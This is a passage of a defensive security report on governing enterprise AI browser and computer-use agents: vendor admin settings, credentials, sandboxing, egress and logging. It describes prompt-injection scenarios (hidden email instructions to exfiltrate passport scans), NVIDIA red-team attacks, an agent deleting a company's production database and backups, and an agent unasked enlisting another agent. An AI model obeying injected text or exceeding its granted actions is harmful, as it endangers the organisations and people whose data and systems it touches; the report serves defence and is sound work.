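On Anthropic's Enterprise plans, an administrator can turn a feature on for the organisation and then grant it only to certain roles. *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security, counts 19 capabilities that roles control and notes that a role can only restrict features already enabled for the organisation. On the smaller Team plans, administrators can only turn a feature on or off for everyone. Claude in Chrome has its own permission, so access to Cowork does not automatically include the extension.

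Administrators can take groups from the company's existing staff directory, as Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes. This saves work, but anyone who can add people to a directory group can then give them access to an agent, possibly without realising it.

Overlapping groups cause subtler mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide*, a user in several groups gets the permissions of all of them. If the finance group has no browser agent but an accountant also belongs to a project group that has one, the accountant gets the agent. Google's rules can have the same result, because a setting for a group overrides the setting for an organisational unit, which is often a department.

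Anthropic's guide also warns against switching to role enforcement before the roles are ready, because every user then loses all permissions and the product has no undo. This mistake would be embarrassing but safe, and someone would report it within minutes, whereas users are unlikely to report having too much access.

### Lists of sites

Anthropic's site list covers both the extension and the built-in browser. Claude can't use a site on the blocklist even if the user has approved it. Anthropic recommends starting with a short allowlist and extending it. The list restricts only Claude, so if a user types a blocked address into the built-in browser, the page still opens, under a notice and with Claude's tools disabled.

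OpenAI's version starts from a default of Allow or Block, and the administrator adds exceptions. If several rules match a site, Block takes precedence. Each rule applies to an origin (the protocol, host and port), so it can't distinguish between pages with the same origin. For example, an administrator can't allow a bank's statements and block its payment form if both have the same origin. The bank account's own permissions would have to set that limit.

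OpenAI lets administrators control uploads, downloads and debugging access separately from site access. An agent could then read a supplier portal but not attach a file, although it could still type confidential text into a form.

Copilot Studio is more permissive. By default, its agents can operate any site or application, according to Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)*. An allowlist, if one is set, stops an agent from acting on other sites but not from opening them. In Microsoft's example, where the list contains only Microsoft's site and the Edge browser, the agent can still open Bing through the search bar but cannot use the page. Opening an address can send data out, so an allowlist does not replace egress control.

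The agent's builder fills in that list and can presumably also empty it. An administrator who wants a limit that the builder can't remove has to set it on the machine. Microsoft suggests doing this with Edge policies distributed through Intune, its device management service. For Copilot's own browsing in Edge, the how-to site Geek Rewind describes similar allow and block policies that users can't override.

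Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists three policies for auto browse, the company's browsing agent: a general setting, a list of permitted addresses and a list of blocked addresses.

None of these lists filters the content of a permitted site. For example, an allowlist may include the company's webmail site, which can contain messages from anyone.

### Lists of applications

An application list has to identify programs reliably. OpenAI recognizes Mac applications and packaged Windows applications by their identifiers, and other Windows programs by their verified publisher and product details. A filename alone is not enough. The administrator needs separate rules for the Mac and Windows versions of the same program, and Block again takes precedence if rules conflict.

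Copilot Studio accepts a product name or the name of a running process, such as "msedge". Names are easier to enter but seem easier to spoof, since one program can use another's name. Microsoft also recommends using Windows' Application Control to limit which programs can run on the machine at all, installing only what the task needs, and giving agents dedicated machines. Microsoft's *Configure where computer use runs* explains that these can be the company's own machines or cloud PCs from a pool governed by the company's usual device policies.

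OpenAI presents its site rules as limits on Browser Use and its application rules as limits on Computer Use, so the site rules may not apply when the agent operates Chrome as a desktop application. An administrator who permits Computer Use should probably keep ordinary browsers off the application list, or at least test whether the site rules apply in that case.

### Limits on approvals

In OpenAI's system, the agent still asks the user to approve a site that the administrator has permitted. The administrator decides whether an ordinary approval lasts for one turn, meaning the agent's work on one message, or for a whole conversation. The administrator also controls, through separate settings, whether users can save an "Always allow" answer for a site, for an application, or for a capability, such as uploading, across all sites. Because extra prompts add to approval fatigue, it makes most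 sense to turn off saved approvals only for sites where a wrong action would do serious damage.

Anthropic gives organisations two settings for its "Automatically approve" mode. One removes the mode from every member's menu. The other only determines whether new tasks start in it, and members can still switch modes during any session. Changing this default does not affect scheduled tasks or users who have already chosen a mode.

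OpenAI instead lets administrators require automatic review, according to its *Managed configuration*. They can also add company rules for the reviewing model, such as treating uploads to unapproved file-sharing services as high risk. Requiring automatic review is easy to defend, since testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But the model may misapply company rules, so any site that must never receive a file needs a block rule. For typed commands, OpenAI's central rules can forbid a command or require an approval prompt, but they can't approve a command in advance.

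In Copilot Studio, a supervisor can receive an email when the agent detects potentially harmful instructions, and the run stops if nobody answers in time. Microsoft warns that a supervisor who did not start the run probably can't see what the agent was doing, and so can't properly judge the request. Naming a manager as supervisor could therefore easily lead to uninformed approvals.

### Connectors, plugins and extensions

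An administrator must enable a Claude connector, and each user must then link their own account. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, says in *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026) that administrators can also remove individual actions from a connector, for everyone or by role. They might let an agent draft emails but never send them.

That limit achieves little if the agent can also open webmail in a signed-in browser, so the administrator has to block the webmail site too. Clinton similarly warns that an agent without a delete tool could delete something through an engineer's browser.

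Anthropic also has a setting that lets members permanently approve connector tools that write or change data. It is off by default, and while it is off, Claude ignores any such approvals that members saved earlier. Read-only tools are exempt only if the connector labels them as read-only. Most custom connectors don't, so their users have to approve even a harmless search in each task. An organisation that builds its own connectors could avoid many unnecessary prompts by adding the labels.

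Owners choose one of four states for each plugin, which bundles extra abilities for Claude. A "required" plugin stays installed, but members can turn off one that is "installed by default". Members can add an "available" plugin themselves and can't see one marked "not available". Claude's desktop extensions have a separate allowlist, which was off by default when Anthropic introduced it in 2025.

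OpenAI lets administrators restrict the Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers behind connectors. Codex enables a server only if both its name and its command or web address match an approved entry, and an empty list disables all servers. This check prevents an unknown server from using an approved name, but it does not detect whether the operator of an approved server has changed what the server does.

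In Copilot Studio, administrators can use Microsoft's data policies to sort connectors into business, non-business and blocked groups. Microsoft no longer lets any agent be exempt from these policies. Unsorted connectors go into a default group, so administrators should check which group that is before new connectors become available.

### Requirements, defaults and the order of policies

In OpenAI's Codex, a requirement is a setting that users can't relax, and a default is a starting value that they can change within the limits set by requirements. If a user changes a managed default during a session, the change lasts until Codex next starts. Google's *Set Chrome policies for users or browsers* makes the same distinction between enforced policies and changeable defaults. Defaults may be fine for convenience settings, but restrictions that matter for security should be requirements.

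Codex can receive requirements from three sources. In June 2026, OpenAI gave this order, from highest to lowest:

1. requirements from OpenAI's cloud service;
2. preferences that the company's device management sends to Macs;
3. a file on the computer.

Codex takes each setting from the highest-priority source that defines it. Suppose the cloud policy limits the agent to reading files, while the configuration file on the computer allows writing and lists approved connectors. The agent can only read files because the cloud policy takes priority, but the connector list still applies because the cloud policy doesn't set one.

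Anthropic uses a different order of precedence for desktop extensions. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Enterprise Configuration*, policies on the machine override the allowlist an owner sets in the app. An administrator who manages both products can't assume that the cloud setting overrides the local one.

OpenAI has changed how its cloud service applies rules to users in overlapping groups. In June, Codex applied only the first group rule that matched a user, even if that rule left some settings blank. By November, several policies could apply to one user, in order from top to bottom. But if a matching policy has the option "Stops after match", Codex skips everything below it, including the baseline for the whole workspace. A company could therefore block an application in its baseline without the block reaching one of its groups. OpenAI lets administrators preview the policy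 for any affected user, which seems the best way to catch this.

OpenAI's documentation and source code differ on what happens if Codex can't fetch its cloud requirements. According to the June documentation, Codex first looks for a valid saved copy and, if it has none and the download fails, continues without the requirements. According to a comment in the source code, Codex instead refuses to load its configuration for business accounts. The two may describe different versions. Administrators can test this by disconnecting a newly installed machine. They can also put the most important restrictions in the local file, which doesn't depend on a download.

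### How the products compare

| Product and date of its settings | Starting position | Narrowest target | Site and application limits | What others can still change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude in Chrome and the built-in browser, November 2026 | Both on | Role, for the extension on Enterprise plans | One site list for both browsers | Users choose which browser Claude prefers. |
| OpenAI: browser and computer use in Codex, June and November 2026 | Allowed unless a policy disables it | Group | Sites by origin, applications by verified identity | Users can change defaults within the requirements. |
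| Microsoft: Copilot Studio, March and June 2026 | Any site or application | Environment | Optional list of sites and applications | The agent's builder sets the list. |
| Microsoft: Windows machines that run these agents, March 2026 | Depends on the machine's policies | Machine | Edge policies and Application Control | The agent's builder can't relax limits set on the machine. |
| Google: Gemini in Chrome, May 2026 | On | Organisational unit or group | Permitted and blocked addresses for auto browse | Users can change defaults but not enforced policies. |

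OpenAI has the most detailed controls in this comparison, so administrators also have more settings they could misconfigure. In Copilot Studio, more depends on the agent's builder and on the machine. Microsoft has since made computer use in Copilot Studio generally available, according to a notice reposted by the IT company itelio, so some of the March details may have changed.

In April 2026, Google announced that auto browse was available to eligible business users in the United States, but in May its administrator page still had a note that it was unavailable to managed users. Administrators who had put off setting a site list because of that note may already have needed one.

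### Defaults that change

In late August 2026, Anthropic listed both Claude in Chrome and the built-in browser as off by default on Enterprise plans. By 1 November, both were on unless the customer had turned them off. Organisations subject to HIPAA, the American health privacy law, were an exception if they had enabled Anthropic's HIPAA settings.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's exception for customers who had already turned a feature off also covers those who left it off by default. A customer who wanted the browser off in August had no reason to touch the switch, because it was already off. Administrators should set every important switch explicitly, even when they want the default, and check it again after product updates. They can't rely on users to alert them, since Anthropic does not automatically notify users when an Enterprise owner turns these browsers on.

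Other features are on by default too. Users can import cookies into Claude's built-in browser unless an owner turns this setting off, and turning it off doesn't delete cookies they have already imported. Microsoft's hosted browser was also on by default when Microsoft announced the setting for it in 2025, according to a notice reposted by itelio.

A change of model can matter as much as a change of settings. Clinton describes an internal Anthropic agent that helped staff respond to outages and security incidents. In November 2025, the company moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. During an incident, the agent found the cause before a human arrived and, without being asked, used Slack to get another agent to write a fix. A human reviewed the fix before it went into use, so no harm followed. But nobody had planned for the two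 agents to work together, and an administrator watching only the settings would have seen no change.

Administrators also need to know how fast a new restriction takes effect. Google's policies usually apply within minutes but can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone. Anthropic's ban on cookie imports can take an hour to reach a running desktop app. Clinton says Anthropic's switch for disabling all connectors works immediately, even in active sessions, which makes it more useful in an emergency.

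### Personal accounts on work machines

All these settings are tied to the organisation's account. If an employee signs in to a personal account instead, most of them no longer apply, but the agent may still have access to company files and to company sites where the employee is signed in.

An administrator can deploy a Chrome policy that limits which organisation's accounts work with the Claude in Chrome extension. That policy does not cover Claude's desktop app or another company's extension. According to a 2025 version of Google's policy list, Chrome can also restrict which Google accounts users may set as the browser's main account and can require a separate profile for work. A separate profile keeps an agent in the personal profile away from work sessions, at least until the employee signs in to a work site there.

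OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes how a company can block ChatGPT workspaces through its own network. The company's network service labels every request to ChatGPT with the workspaces the company permits. ChatGPT then hides all other workspaces, including personal ones, and shows an error if none remain. To add the label, the service must decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again.

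This leaves two gaps. People can use ChatGPT without signing in, so the company has to block that part of the site separately. ChatGPT's desktop and mobile apps also reject unfamiliar security certificates, so the company must install its own on each managed device. Blocking the apps' addresses instead would also cut off company accounts. The label works only on traffic that passes through the company's service, which a personal laptop at home does not use.

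### The case for and against a ban

An organisation could ban agents altogether. The best argument for a ban is that the available controls are new, incomplete and liable to change, while a mistake in a signed-in account can be irreversible. A ban is also much easier to explain than a list of permitted origins. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners already advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive work, which is close to a ban for a small firm that handles mostly confidential records and has no full-time administrator.

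Clinton argues that refusing requests leads to "shadow adoption", in which employees use agents that the security team cannot monitor or switch off. He thinks people go around the security team mainly because the approved route is slow. He also thinks that, for many organisations, the most likely threat from agents is a data leak after someone connects company systems through a personal agent with too little oversight.

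Clinton works for a company that sells agents, and he gives no figures for how many employees ignore a ban. His argument is still plausible, because a written ban does not by itself block a browser extension. To enforce the ban, the organisation needs network blocking and restrictions on extensions, which is much the same work that managed use requires, so a ban saves less effort than it appears to.

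Most organisations would do better to ban only personal agents on work machines, desktop control until somebody has tested its settings, and any agent in payment systems. They also need to offer an approved agent for ordinary work reasonably soon, or the bans will push people towards unmanaged ones.

### Worked example: a finance department of 200 people

A company that wants to give its finance department a browser agent might choose OpenAI's, because administrators can use its policies to set separate site rules for one group. In Anthropic's product, the site list and approval-mode settings apply to the whole organisation, so any change to them for finance would also affect other departments.

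Before choosing settings, the company can ask the four questions Clinton uses to assess an agent: what untrusted content it reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much harm it could cause, and whether anyone can see what it did. In finance, supplier emails and invoices are untrusted, and payments are the greatest danger. The rollout therefore starts with public data and never includes access to the bank. The numbers and time limits below are illustrative.

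| Stage | People | Settings | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation, two weeks | Two administrators with test accounts | Browser Use and Computer Use are off for the whole department. Work machines accept only the company's ChatGPT workspace. | The test accounts can't start the agent, open a personal workspace or use ChatGPT signed out. |
| Public data, four weeks | 10 | The built-in browser is on and the Chrome extension off. Site access is Block by default, with five public sites allowed, such as exchange rates and company registers. Uploads, debugging access, browser history and data imports are off. Users can't save approvals. | At least 400 tasks, with no action beyond the request and no access to a blocked test site. |
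| Reading company data, six weeks | 40 | The supplier portal joins the list, through accounts that can only read. Downloads from it are allowed. | In a sample of 100 results, errors are no more common than in manual work. In a drill, an administrator stops the agent for everyone within an hour. |
| Preparing entries, eight weeks | 100 | Portal accounts can save drafts but can't submit them or change bank details. Automatic review is off for the portal, so the user approves each request. | Colleagues who check the drafts find no error that the user should have caught, for four weeks running. |
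| General use | Up to 200 | Users can save approvals for the public sites only. Banks, payroll and payment systems stay blocked, and Computer Use stays off. | The company reviews the settings every three months and after any change of model or default. |

The pilot group's policy goes above the workspace baseline with "Stops after match" turned off, so the baseline still supplies any settings the pilot policy leaves unset. An administrator should preview the result for one person in the pilot group, one outside it, and one who belongs to two groups.

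If the agent makes no mistakes in 400 independent pilot tasks, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. At the pilot's pace of ten tasks per person each week, 200 people would run 2,000 tasks a week, which at that rate would include 15 unauthorised actions. The pilot tasks also aren't really independent, because the same ten people repeat similar work on the same five sites. A clean result would therefore justify moving to read-only accounts, but not letting the agent make payments.

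If the agent takes an unauthorised action at any stage, the company should remove the site involved from the list for everyone and return to the previous stage until it knows the cause. One administrator should be able to decide this alone, at any hour. Moving to the next stage can wait for a meeting with the head of finance, who may well conclude that only 120 of the 200 people have work that suits the agent.

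## Limiting the damage: accounts, credentials, isolation and network access

An organisation that uses computer-use agents should assume that some injected instructions will succeed. In Anthropic's coding test, the automated attacker occasionally succeeded against Claude Opus 5 even with the model's safeguards on. Most real attacks are probably cruder, but nobody can predict which will work, so the organisation has to decide beforehand what a hijacked agent could do.

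Controls that limit the damage an agent can do must work whatever the model decides. OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls, such as a policy that blocks an unapproved destination, from advisory checks, such as a second model that recommends escalation. It warns against relying on advisory checks alone to prevent anything that must never happen automatically. Security specialists from Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, say "The model is never the control," according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*.

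### What NVIDIA's red team kept finding

For six months, NVIDIA's AI red team, whose job is to attack systems in order to test them, assessed agents ranging from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. Most were connected to a chat service. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four weaknesses that recurred in the agents the team could exploit:

- people could use an agent that held somebody else's credentials, just by being on the internal network;
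- the agent's tools could run arbitrary code;
- nothing restricted its outgoing connections;
- passwords, keys or tokens lay in plain text where the agent could read them.

The testers often got past the model easily by claiming to be administrators or to be "debugging". One agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers direct control of its machine. Lists of permitted commands helped little, because an ordinary command, such as one that installs a software package, can run an attacker's code.

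Blocking outgoing connections slowed the testers down, because they then had to do everything through the agent and restart the session whenever it began refusing. They could still get it to reveal secrets in the chat window by gradually escalating their requests.

NVIDIA gives no counts, so its findings don't show how common each weakness is, and it has its own sandbox to promote. But the team admits that a control it recommends stopped only some of its attacks, which makes the account more credible. The account also shows why blocking the network is not enough if the agent can read a password.

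### An account of its own

When an agent works through an employee's account, the log shows only the employee's name, so nobody can tell from it whether the employee acted, the agent followed a request, or the agent acted in an unexpected way. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, therefore recommends giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the person or system they work for. An administrator can also give a separate account fewer rights and close it without locking the employee out.

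FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* gives the example of a purchasing specialist who can open several document stores. An agent that summarises documents in one of them may need permission only to read a single dataset, not to change records or search elsewhere.

Giving an agent a separate account can also expose data to people who aren't allowed to see it. Suppose an agent serving the personnel department can read all personnel files, but any employee can message it. An employee could then get a colleague's salary by asking the agent. Security engineers call a program tricked into misusing its authority a "confused deputy". NVIDIA's remedy is to restrict each agent to named users and match its permissions to those of the person asking. Amazon and SANS similarly recommend applying the user's permissions when the system retrieves the data, before any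 of it reaches the model.

Together with a limit on the task, these rules allow only what all three sets of permissions have in common:

allowed actions = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's scope

For example, suppose a payroll clerk can read and edit both salaries and overtime. The agent's account can read salaries, overtime and calendars but edit nothing, and the task is to report this month's overtime. The agent can then read overtime and nothing else. An injected request to copy salaries fails because it is outside the task, even though both the clerk and the agent's account can read them.

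Backups need different credentials from the data they protect. In May 2026, an agent working on a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, ran into mismatched credentials and deleted a production database and its backups. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. The Amazon and SANS specialists recommend backups that nobody can alter, in storage the agent's credentials can't access. This would have saved PocketOS's backups without anyone having to predict why the agent would delete them.

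### Credentials tied to one task

A short-lived credential can tie the agent's access to a particular user, task and resource. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to add this week's sales to a report. Under the arrangement that OpenAI describes, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The analyst signs in through the company's usual system, and the machine running the agent proves its identity separately.
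2. The company's system creates a task token, a piece of data that identifies the analyst and the agent and states the permitted purpose and scope.
3. The harness exchanges the task token for narrower credentials, one for reading the sales database and one for editing the report.
4. The database checks who is acting, on whose behalf and within what limits before it returns anything.
5. The credentials expire when the task ends.

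A credential limited to one recipient and one task is much less useful to a thief than a permanent key. The report service should reject a credential meant for the database, and no service should accept it after the task ends. Until then, anyone who holds an ordinary token can still use it with its intended recipient. The Demonstrating Proof of Possession standard removes much of this risk by requiring the sender to prove that it also holds a secret key.

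An attacker who injects instructions doesn't need to steal a credential, though, because the hijacked agent already holds a valid one. Even if that credential expires after ten minutes, the agent can copy a database in one. Limiting what a credential permits therefore protects better against injection than making it expire sooner. Many older tokens can grant only broad categories of access, such as "read mail". NIST points to a newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows finer permissions, such as permission to make a single payment to a named payee.

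This arrangement suits connectors and company systems that can check such tokens. Computer-use agents often work on websites that accept only a session cookie. On those sites, the closest substitute is a separate account with a restricted role, if the site offers one.

### What NIST has proposed

NIST is trying to adapt existing identity standards to agents. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a possible demonstration project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and asked for comments. Its scope includes telling agents apart from people, authorising agents, linking them to the user who delegated the work, logging what they do, and tracking where their instructions and data came from. A payment system could use this tracking to refuse a payment based on an email from an unknown sender.

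Booth and colleagues also asked questions that nobody has answered well. One is how to give an agent the least access it needs when no one can fully predict what it will have to do. Another is whether a user who is allowed to see several pieces of data separately should also be allowed to see what an agent infers by combining them.

More than 600 responses followed. In August, NIST criticised five common practices: sharing credentials with agents, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under a local user's account, and relying too heavily on human approval. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles.

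According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST's principles treat every agent as an accountable identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it. An agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, so that the limits hold whatever the model decides. NIST holds that stopping a confused deputy requires combining several of the principles.

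These are design principles, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't meet all of them. A practice guide with worked examples is still to come. In November, the NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, was still inviting comments on its page *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. David Soto, head of security at Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting".

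Home users will probably wait longest for these protections. The October principles cover consumers as well, but the February proposal put enterprises first because they have more control over their agents and the systems those agents use. Standards bodies are working on ways to give a consumer's agent its own proof of identity, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. Until then, some home users can get part of the benefit by opening a second account for the agent with less in it.

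### Signing in without showing the password

A password manager can sign an agent in without the model ever receiving the password. When the agent reaches a sign-in page, the harness pauses it and hands the step to the password manager. The password manager checks that the site's address matches the saved one, asks the user to confirm if that setting is on, and fills in the form directly. The model gets the next screenshot only after the form is gone. The address check also protects against imitation sign-in pages that look identical to the real one.

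For this to work, the harness must withhold both the password and the page from the model. A model that can read the contents of form fields, run a script on the page or click "show password" may still obtain the password. The hidden password form in ChatGPT's cloud browser is meant to prevent this.

OpenAI recommends the same separation for the keys and tokens that agents use to call company services, with a credential manager that stores them and keeps their use out of the model's context. NVIDIA's red team found secrets in environment variables, which are settings that a running program can read. Programmers often put secrets there, and an agent that can run commands can print them. The team also found tokens in command histories, configuration files and code repositories. It advises loading a secret only into the memory of the process that needs it.

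These measures protect the password, but the agent can still use the signed-in session. In an email account, it could read and send messages, and perhaps set up a forwarding rule that keeps copying mail to an attacker after the session ends. In other accounts, it could create a new access key or change the recovery address. Some sites ask for the password again before such changes, which helps unless the password manager fills it in automatically. Users should set the password manager to ask for confirmation each time it fills in a password for accounts where these changes would matter.

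Users can also expose a password to the model by typing it into the chat. NIST warns that an agent can request credentials through a feature for asking users questions. An injected instruction could make it do so.

### Where the agent's code runs

Anthropic offers the same agent with three kinds of isolation. In a cloud session, Claude works on a temporary machine that Anthropic creates for that session and removes afterwards. This machine can't reach the user's home or company network. If an injected instruction makes Claude run a malicious program there, the program can't attack a printer or file server on the user's network, and it is removed with the machine.

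Organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans can also run sessions locally. The commands and code that Claude writes then run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, on the user's computer. Claude's conversation handling, its reading and writing of connected folders, its web fetches and its local plugin servers run directly on the device, outside the virtual machine. Permission checks in the app control this access. A plugin's local server has the same permissions as any other program the user runs, so a malicious plugin could do damage outside the virtual machine.

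Anthropic's *Computer use safety* confirms that direct desktop control has no such barrier. If Claude deletes files through the real file manager, running its code in a virtual machine does not protect them.

A barrier in the operating system or a virtual machine is stronger than a check in the agent's own app. The app can inspect a command before it starts, but NVIDIA points out that it can't monitor what happens once that command launches another program. Operating-system restrictions cover every program inside the sandbox, however it started. NVIDIA recommends blocking all writes outside the working folder and all changes to configuration files, even those inside the folder. Some of these files contain commands that another program later runs outside the sandbox, so an attacker who can edit one may not need to escape the sandbox.

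Isolation limits where code runs, but not what the agent does through the accounts it may use. An agent on a perfectly isolated cloud machine can still forward an inbox to a stranger if its email connector can send messages, because the mail provider receives a valid request and carries it out. So the most isolated agent isn't always the safest. A desktop agent on a spare computer with one application and a restricted account may be able to do less harm than a cloud agent connected to a company's email, files and customer records.

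### Default-deny networking and its exceptions

A default-deny egress rule blocks every outgoing connection except those to listed destinations. If a malicious program in the sandbox tries to upload files to an attacker's server or let the attacker connect to the machine, the connection fails. NVIDIA also recommends controlling which servers the sandbox uses to look up internet addresses, because an attacker can hide stolen data in the name being looked up.

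OpenAI (2026) describes a less rigid version for its own staff's coding agents. The company allows expected destinations, blocks some, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It also restricts web searches to its stored copies of pages, so a request containing stolen data would presumably not reach the attacker's site.

The list of destinations covers less than its name suggests. Anthropic documents several exceptions for Cowork:

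| Route out | Does the egress rule cover it? | What limits it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the sandbox | Yes | |
| Web fetch, cloud session | No | Anthropic restricts it to search results and addresses the user has shared. |
| Web fetch, local session | Yes | |
| Web search | No | On business plans, an owner can turn it off. |
| Connectors | No | An administrator can remove the connector or some of its actions. |
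| Claude in Chrome | No | An administrator can turn it off or set a site list. |

An egress rule on one machine can't block a search that runs on the provider's servers. In the version of Claude Desktop for companies that get their models through another provider, the egress list covers web fetch and sandboxed commands but not web search, according to Anthropic's *Web tools*. Different parts of that version also find the company's web proxy (a server that relays and can inspect traffic) in different ways, and Anthropic warns that some traffic doesn't use it at all. A network team that checks only the proxy may therefore miss suspicious traffic.

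Connectors are harder to restrict. A company that uses an outside mail service has to permit connections to it, and a rule based on network destination can't distinguish a message to a colleague from one to a criminal, because both go through the same service. Only the connector or the mail service can check the recipient.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio has a similar gap. Its site list doesn't stop an agent from opening an unlisted page, so a company using it also needs to block unlisted pages on the machine or the network. Administrators of either product can test for gaps by setting up their own unlisted web address, asking the agent to reach it through each available tool, and checking whether any requests arrive.

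Default egress settings also vary. According to *Six practical security and governance steps for adopting Claude Cowork*, a guide by the security vendor Geordie AI, egress is off for new Enterprise customers. On Team plans it is on, but limited to package managers, the services from which programs download add-on software. Packages can themselves contain an attacker's code, as NVIDIA's testers showed, though that code still couldn't reach most destinations. The guide adds that changes apply only to new sessions, so an administrator who tightens the rule during an attack must also end the sessions already running.

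### Measuring the damage an agent could do

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing agents. The reachable surface is everything an agent can access, do and connect to. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious thing the agent can finish before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

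Suppose an employee of a housing association asks an agent each morning to go through a shared mailbox and list new repair requests in a spreadsheet. One email contains hidden text that tells the agent to find tenants' passport scans, send them to an outside address and delete the email, and the model follows these instructions.

In the broad configuration, the agent works in the employee's signed-in browser and acts without asking for approval. In the narrow configuration, it has its own account, which can read only the repairs mailbox and edit only one spreadsheet. It uses connectors that can't send or delete messages, and it runs on a temporary cloud machine with outbound network access, web search and web fetch turned off.

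| Measure | Broad configuration | Narrow configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Every mailbox, file and website the employee can use, with the power to send, upload and delete | Repair requests and one spreadsheet |
| Effective blast radius | Stolen identity documents, deleted files, and messages or payments in the employee's name | False or missing repairs, or a damaged spreadsheet |
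| Maximum completed effect | A stranger receives the passport scans | A false list stays in place until an employee checks it |

The model makes the same mistake in both cases, but in the narrow configuration it can't find the scans and has no obvious way to send them if it could. This limits two parts of the lethal trifecta, since the agent has no route to the outside and sees much less private data.

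Requiring approval before the agent sends email would make the broad configuration safer, but the agent would already have read the scans by then and could still upload them through a website. OpenAI similarly says that when an agent drafts replies to customers, approving the final message does not undo the agent's earlier access to data or block other ways of sending that data out.

The narrow configuration can still cause harm. If an injected instruction makes the agent leave out a report of a gas leak, somebody could get hurt. The employee can guard against that by comparing the number of emails with the number of spreadsheet rows. Some spreadsheet programs also fetch web addresses in formulas, and the agent's egress rule doesn't cover those requests because they come from the spreadsheet service. A tenant's address hidden in such a formula could leak, so the connector should accept only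 plain text.

### What the limits cost

The narrow agent is noticeably less useful because it can't reply to tenants, look up a plumber or open a photo they share through a link. Somebody also has to create its account, set its permissions and review them when the job changes. Spending an afternoon on this is worthwhile for a task that runs every morning, but hardly for one that an employee does once.

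Network restrictions cause the most trouble in research, where nobody knows in advance which sites the agent will need. A short list of allowed sites makes the task impossible, and asking for approval of every new site brings back the approval fatigue that the controls were supposed to avoid. Blocking all outbound traffic can hinder even office tasks. Geordie AI notes that Claude then can't install a missing software library for handling PDFs or drawing charts.

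NVIDIA tries to limit this friction by letting an agent freely read and write files in its working folder, except configuration files. The most sensitive files stay blocked even if the user approves access. The company deploying the agent can permit other specific operations a task needs, and the user decides on the rest case by case. This works well for coding, where most of the work happens in one folder, but less well for a browser agent that works across many sites.

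Often the easiest solution is to split the job between two agents. One agent browses the open web but has no accounts or private files, while the other works with company records but can't reach the web. The user copies the first agent's results to the second, which takes a minute or two. The copied text may still contain an injected instruction, but the second agent has no open connection through which to send the records out.

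## Logging, detecting and responding to incidents

Even a tightly limited agent can add a false repair request to a spreadsheet or leave out a real one. Somebody then has to notice the error, work out what the agent did and correct the spreadsheet. This requires records that the organisation, the vendor or the affected service was already keeping.

### What a useful record contains

OpenAI says security teams should record, at minimum, who or what started the work, which agent did it and for what task, the relevant context and policy, each action and its destination, any approvals and blocks, and the result. They also need a way to match these entries with the company's other security logs.

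The forged supplier email, which led an agent to enter a criminal's bank account in a purchasing portal, is a good test of such a record.

| Question | What the record should hold | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The employee's name, the time and the exact request | Nobody can tell a requested change from one the agent made unprompted. |
| Which agent and session? | The product, the model and a session number | The portal's log shows only the employee. |
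| What did it read? | The email's identifier and sender, and the portal page | Nobody can find the forged email or its other recipients. |
| What did it do? | "Changed account number, clicked Save" | Investigators have to guess from the result. |
| Who approved it? | The answer and the text of the prompt | Nobody knows whether the prompt showed the new number. |
| What changed? | The old and new account numbers | The company can't easily restore the old one. |

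The last entry should come from the portal itself, because an agent may assume without checking that an action worked, and a hijacked agent may leave the harmful part out of its report.

Screen control is harder to record because a click's coordinates mean little without the screenshot. A harness that works with named controls can log "clicked Save", which is shorter and much easier to search. If the model writes a script to operate the interface, the log must include every step the script ran, because a loop of a few lines can change a thousand records.

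OpenAI recommends combining logs from several sources. An access gateway, the checkpoint that requests pass through, records the attempted action and the authority behind it. Monitoring on the computer shows the machine's state, and harness logs can often show the purpose of the action and which credentials the agent used. With all of these, responders can distinguish attempts that a control blocked from attempts that succeeded.

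### What the products capture and miss

Anthropic gives business customers two sources of records for Cowork. Its Compliance API, an interface for retrieving session records, covers Cowork on the web and on mobile. Anthropic doesn't mention the API covering sessions that run on an employee's computer, so administrators shouldn't assume those are included. Owners on Team and Enterprise plans can also stream Cowork events to their own monitoring tools through the OpenTelemetry standard. Users can review past runs of scheduled tasks on a page in the app.

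OpenAI's guide explains what to collect but does not list which events OpenAI's own browser, desktop and local tools record, so a customer has to ask about each tool separately.

Some gaps follow from how the agents work, whichever company supplies them:

| Where the agent works | Most useful record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | The request, with its recipient and content | Why the agent made the request |
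| User's signed-in browser | The harness's list of pages and actions | The website can't tell the agent from the user. |
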